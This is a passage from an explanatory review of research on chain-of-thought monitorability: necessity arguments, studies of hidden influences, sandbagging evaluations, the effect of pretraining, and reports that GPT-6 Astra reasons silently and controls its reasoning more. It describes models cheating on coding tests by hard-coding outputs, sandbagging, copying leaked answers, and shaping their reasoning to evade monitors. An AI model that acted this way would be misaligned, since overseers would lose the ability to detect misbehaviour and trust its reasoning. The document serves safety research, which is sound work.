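Most of the experiments so far changed the reward while keeping the model fixed, but developers change both from one released model to the next. Each generation starts from stronger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue large amounts of text before any training with rewards. A stronger model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, so a shift toward direct answering may come from the model instead of the reward.

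### When the answer has to pass through the text

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be trusted on hard tasks because the model needs it to reach the answer. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the model can perform in one pass through its layers, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to answer. As Bürger and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier studies caught models hiding the influence of a hint because the tasks were easy enough for the model to find its answer internally and use the text only to justify it. The model can't do this on a task where it needs the text, so a monitor should be able to read how it reached the answer.

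Whether a model needs the text depends on the task as well as the model. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of one small Llama model with a billion parameters, each trained to answer in a different way. They used school maths problems (GSM8K) and commonsense questions (ECQA):

| How the model reaches its answer | GSM8K accuracy | ECQA accuracy |
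|---|---|---|
| Directly | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| After written reasoning | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| After a few internal states instead of text | 56.1% | 64.4% |

Writing raised accuracy by 36 points on maths and lowered it by 5 on commonsense questions. The model in the last row feeds the output of its final layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. This gave it about 84% of the accuracy gain from writing, with nothing for a monitor to read. The result shows a gap in the necessity argument. A hard task forces a model to store its intermediate results somewhere, but that has to be the text only if the model's design allows nowhere else.

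A model that needs written reasoning to solve a problem may also be able to skip it by copying a leaked answer. When Ferreira and colleagues trained the version that reasons in writing, they added the correct answer to some questions as a user's guess. Its GSM8K accuracy was then 59.5% without such a hint and 98.6% with one, which it could copy without doing any arithmetic. Monitors could often catch this in maths because the working led to a different number from the one the model gave, a mismatch known as visible bypass. Such mismatches are rarer on commonsense questions, where several lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

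### Needed text that still leaves out an influence

Bürger and colleagues put the argument to the test in October 2026. They first split "necessary" into levels, according to what the model needs the text for. Their example of a model that cheats on a coding task shows the differences:

| What the model needs the text for | How the cheating might look |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The task is simple, and so is the cheat, such as hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect |
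| The answer | The model has to write to understand the task and discover that it can't solve it, but hard-coding the outputs takes no planning |
| The answer and the cheating | Thoughts of cheating tilt the long working at several points, but the model devotes no stretch of it to the cheat |
| A run of consecutive steps devoted to the cheating | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it at length |

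A monitor is most likely to detect cheating in the last case. In the others, the model can write at length about the hard part of the task while writing little or nothing about the cheat.

In the thyroid diagnoses described earlier, the model left out a factor that influenced its answer but did not bypass its written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced the answer mostly through text that the model needed, yet that text almost never gave sex as a reason.

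A second entry in the records, "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone), gave the same result. It influenced at least 24% of the correct diagnoses, and adding it after the model had settled on an answer reproduced only about 14% of its effect. In a separate test with 48 possible conditions, the reasoning also acknowledged the influence of sex and age much less often than it should have. The judge model counted a factor as acknowledged only if the reasoning used it, because models often restate the whole record and then ignore most of it. The judge agreed with human labels about 93% to 95% of the time.

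The study treats writing as necessary when the model has a less than 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. This test is somewhat loose, because the researchers forced an answer by adding "The final answer is:" immediately after the question, a format the model had not practised. With training, the model might have learned to diagnose some of these patients directly, just as the direct-answer models in the Stanford puzzle study learned to answer without writing. That would change how hard the task is in principle, but it doesn't defend the necessity argument here, because this model did depend on its text.

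Emmons and colleagues found that monitoring was nearly perfect when reasoning was necessary. Bürger and colleagues think those tasks very likely required a long run of steps devoted to what the monitor was looking for, whereas the effect of a patient's sex can be spread thinly over reasoning about something else. They expect monitoring to work when that run is long enough, provided that training hasn't put pressure on the text and the model can't easily control what it writes. Their experiments did not reach that length, so this remains a hypothesis.

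### Changing the model while keeping the reward

OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, comes closest to separating the model's effect from the reward's. It varied reinforcement learning, model size and reasoning effort, and measured monitorability with g-mean squared.

The researchers followed two of OpenAI's large training runs to see how reinforcement learning affects monitorability. It rose in the early steps and then changed little, much as in the smaller runs described earlier. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline with much more training.

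One of its tests, on sandbagging (when a model deliberately does worse than it could), did seem to show a late decline. In an April 2026 follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues traced the decline to noise. For each question, they sampled 30 responses with a cue and 30 without, and originally kept every question where the cue seemed to have an effect. But if a cue does nothing, chance will still make it look effective on up to half of the questions. A monitor that correctly finds no sandbagging in those responses then gets a worse score.

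They fixed this by using 60% of each question's samples to test whether it shows a clear effect and, if it does, scoring the monitor on the other 40%. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed, which is below OpenAI's minimum for reporting a score. The supposed decline is therefore not evidence of concealment. The results don't show that the model remained monitorable either, because it had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor little to detect.

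To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave each of them reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. Differences between these models are therefore better evidence about size than about reward design. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models at levels where their pass rates on standard tests were equal.

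A large model at low effort was harder to monitor than a smaller model that reasoned for longer and reached similar accuracy. OpenAI attributes this to the larger model doing more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen inside the network. Choosing the smaller model means using more computing time or accepting slightly lower accuracy, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The exact relationship with size is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once and a medium-sized one was clearly off the trend.

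Effort had a more consistent effect. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and follow-up questions helped most when the original effort was low. This is a reason to account for effort settings when comparing models, since two models with the same reward and pretraining can differ in monitorability just because one runs at a lower setting.

### What pretraining adds

A year later, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), examined how each stage of development affects two abilities that make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without written reasoning, and the other is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved problem-solving without written reasoning,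 while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability.

The measure of pretraining in this study is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/6 lowers its perplexity to 6. A plausible reason for the link between perplexity and silent reasoning is that ordinary text often states results without the working. To predict what follows "48 times 62 is", a model has to produce 2,976 straight away, so pretraining encourages a kind of direct answering before the developer chooses a reward.

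*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence for the same link. It reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer, and their later training differs, so a correlation across models can't isolate the effect of pretraining. The correlation does suggest that these differences in later training are too small to hide the pattern.

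The necessity argument depends on a limit to how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing, and the model's architecture sets that limit. According to press reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which can send information through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Each extra loop allows more consecutive steps without any text.

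According to these findings, pretraining and architecture determine how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning, and so how much room there is for bypass. Later training affects what the model leaves out of the text it does write. But Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still solve it in writing when it has the chance, and its answer then depends on the text.

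### GPT-6 Astra and the state of visible reasoning

The most recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

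The largest change was in maths without written working. In AISI's tests, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate and rougher analysis, estimates that the tasks Astra gets right half the time without writing are 15 to 40 minutes long, with anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. AISI's figure could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training, but even the 8-minute low end of the rougher estimate is above the 6 minutes for earlier models.

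The change affects tasks that researchers have used as examples of problems that require written reasoning. The AIME competition allows three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. Erasing the written reasoning of open models with up to 32 billion parameters lowered their scores by at least 52 points on AIME and MATH-500. Astra can probably answer many of these problems without writing, so the same test might now show bypass rather than dependence. However, the time a person needs for a problem doesn't directly measure how many consecutive steps it requires. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the key idea is hard to find, and a model that recognises the idea at once may need only a short calculation. Tasks that consist of one long chain of steps, such as combining hundreds of rearrangements, should still require text.

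OpenAI also found lower monitorability in its own tests of Astra. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even a monitor that read the reasoning, actions and outputs did significantly worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Comparing outputs of equal length matters because Astra tends to write less, and shorter reasoning alone would lower the score.

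Controllability, the ability to follow instructions about how to write reasoning, also rose. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI likewise found recent models better at leaving out content that the testers named, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested what models can do when told to, and it has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

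According to OpenAI's safety overview, there is no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. From this, OpenAI infers that the risk of evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The inference holds if the misbehaviour itself needs long planning. It is weaker if a model needs written reasoning for the main task but very little for the misbehaviour, as in the second row of the table of coding examples above. The thyroid results also show that an influence can act through many lines of text that never mention it, even when there is no attempt to hide it. OpenAI also notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

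OpenAI's researchers attribute the drop mainly to Astra's greater ability rather than to its architecture or direct pressure on its reasoning. Nobody outside the company can check this by comparing versions of Astra trained with different rewards. Wang and colleagues' own results are consistent with later training playing some part, since reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both have contributed to the rise in controllability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants as another possible cause. Researchers can't determine from a single released model how much each of these contributed.

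### Comparing rewards across different base models

Differences in direct ability can reverse the apparent effect of a reward. In the toy model, the pull toward reasoning shrinks as direct accuracy catches up. Suppose that written reasoning is right 90% of the time in two models, while direct answers are right 40% of the time in the older one and 80% in the newer one. A length penalty takes 0.10 from responses that use written reasoning. With these invented figures, the pull is:

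| Reward | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only grading | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a length penalty | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The penalty lowers the pull by 0.10 in both models. But comparing the older model trained with the penalty (0.40) to the newer one trained without it (0.10) would wrongly suggest that length penalties encourage models to use their reasoning.

Real gaps between models can be larger than this. On the four-digit multiplications mentioned earlier, writing could add at most 68.5 points to GLM-4.7's accuracy and at most 0.7 to Qwen3.5-397B's. If these problems were used to test how much each model relies on its written reasoning, the results would probably differ greatly, whatever rewards the developers had used.

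*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that GPT-5.4 needed its written reasoning far less than o4-mini did on maths, and credits the gap to reinforcement learning. The same doubt applies here, because GPT-5.4 is a later model, presumably with better pretraining, and may have been able to solve more of those problems without writing. The paper's other comparison has a similar problem, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than the 32-billion-parameter model it is paired with.

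The cleanest way to control for a model's ability to answer without writing is to train copies of one base model with different rewards, as Yu and colleagues did when they added CIR or SR to the reward for right answers. Anwar and colleagues also continued training the same weakened models, so better pretraining can't explain the monitorability they recovered. Researchers who have to compare different base models can first measure how accurately each one answers without writing, then choose tasks on which writing helps them about equally.

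Researchers should measure the models' direct accuracy before reward training starts. Reinforcement learning can improve direct answers, as it did for the Stanford models that had no room to reason, and this is one way a reward moves a model from written reasoning to direct answering. Matching the models on direct accuracy after training would remove part of the effect that the comparison is meant to find.

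Even a well-controlled result may not carry over to a stronger model. If answer-only grading increased reliance on written reasoning because the model couldn't do a task without it, the same grading should have much less effect on a later model that can. Repeating the experiment on the later model would require harder problems, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that existing tests are already too short to measure reliably what Astra can do without writing.
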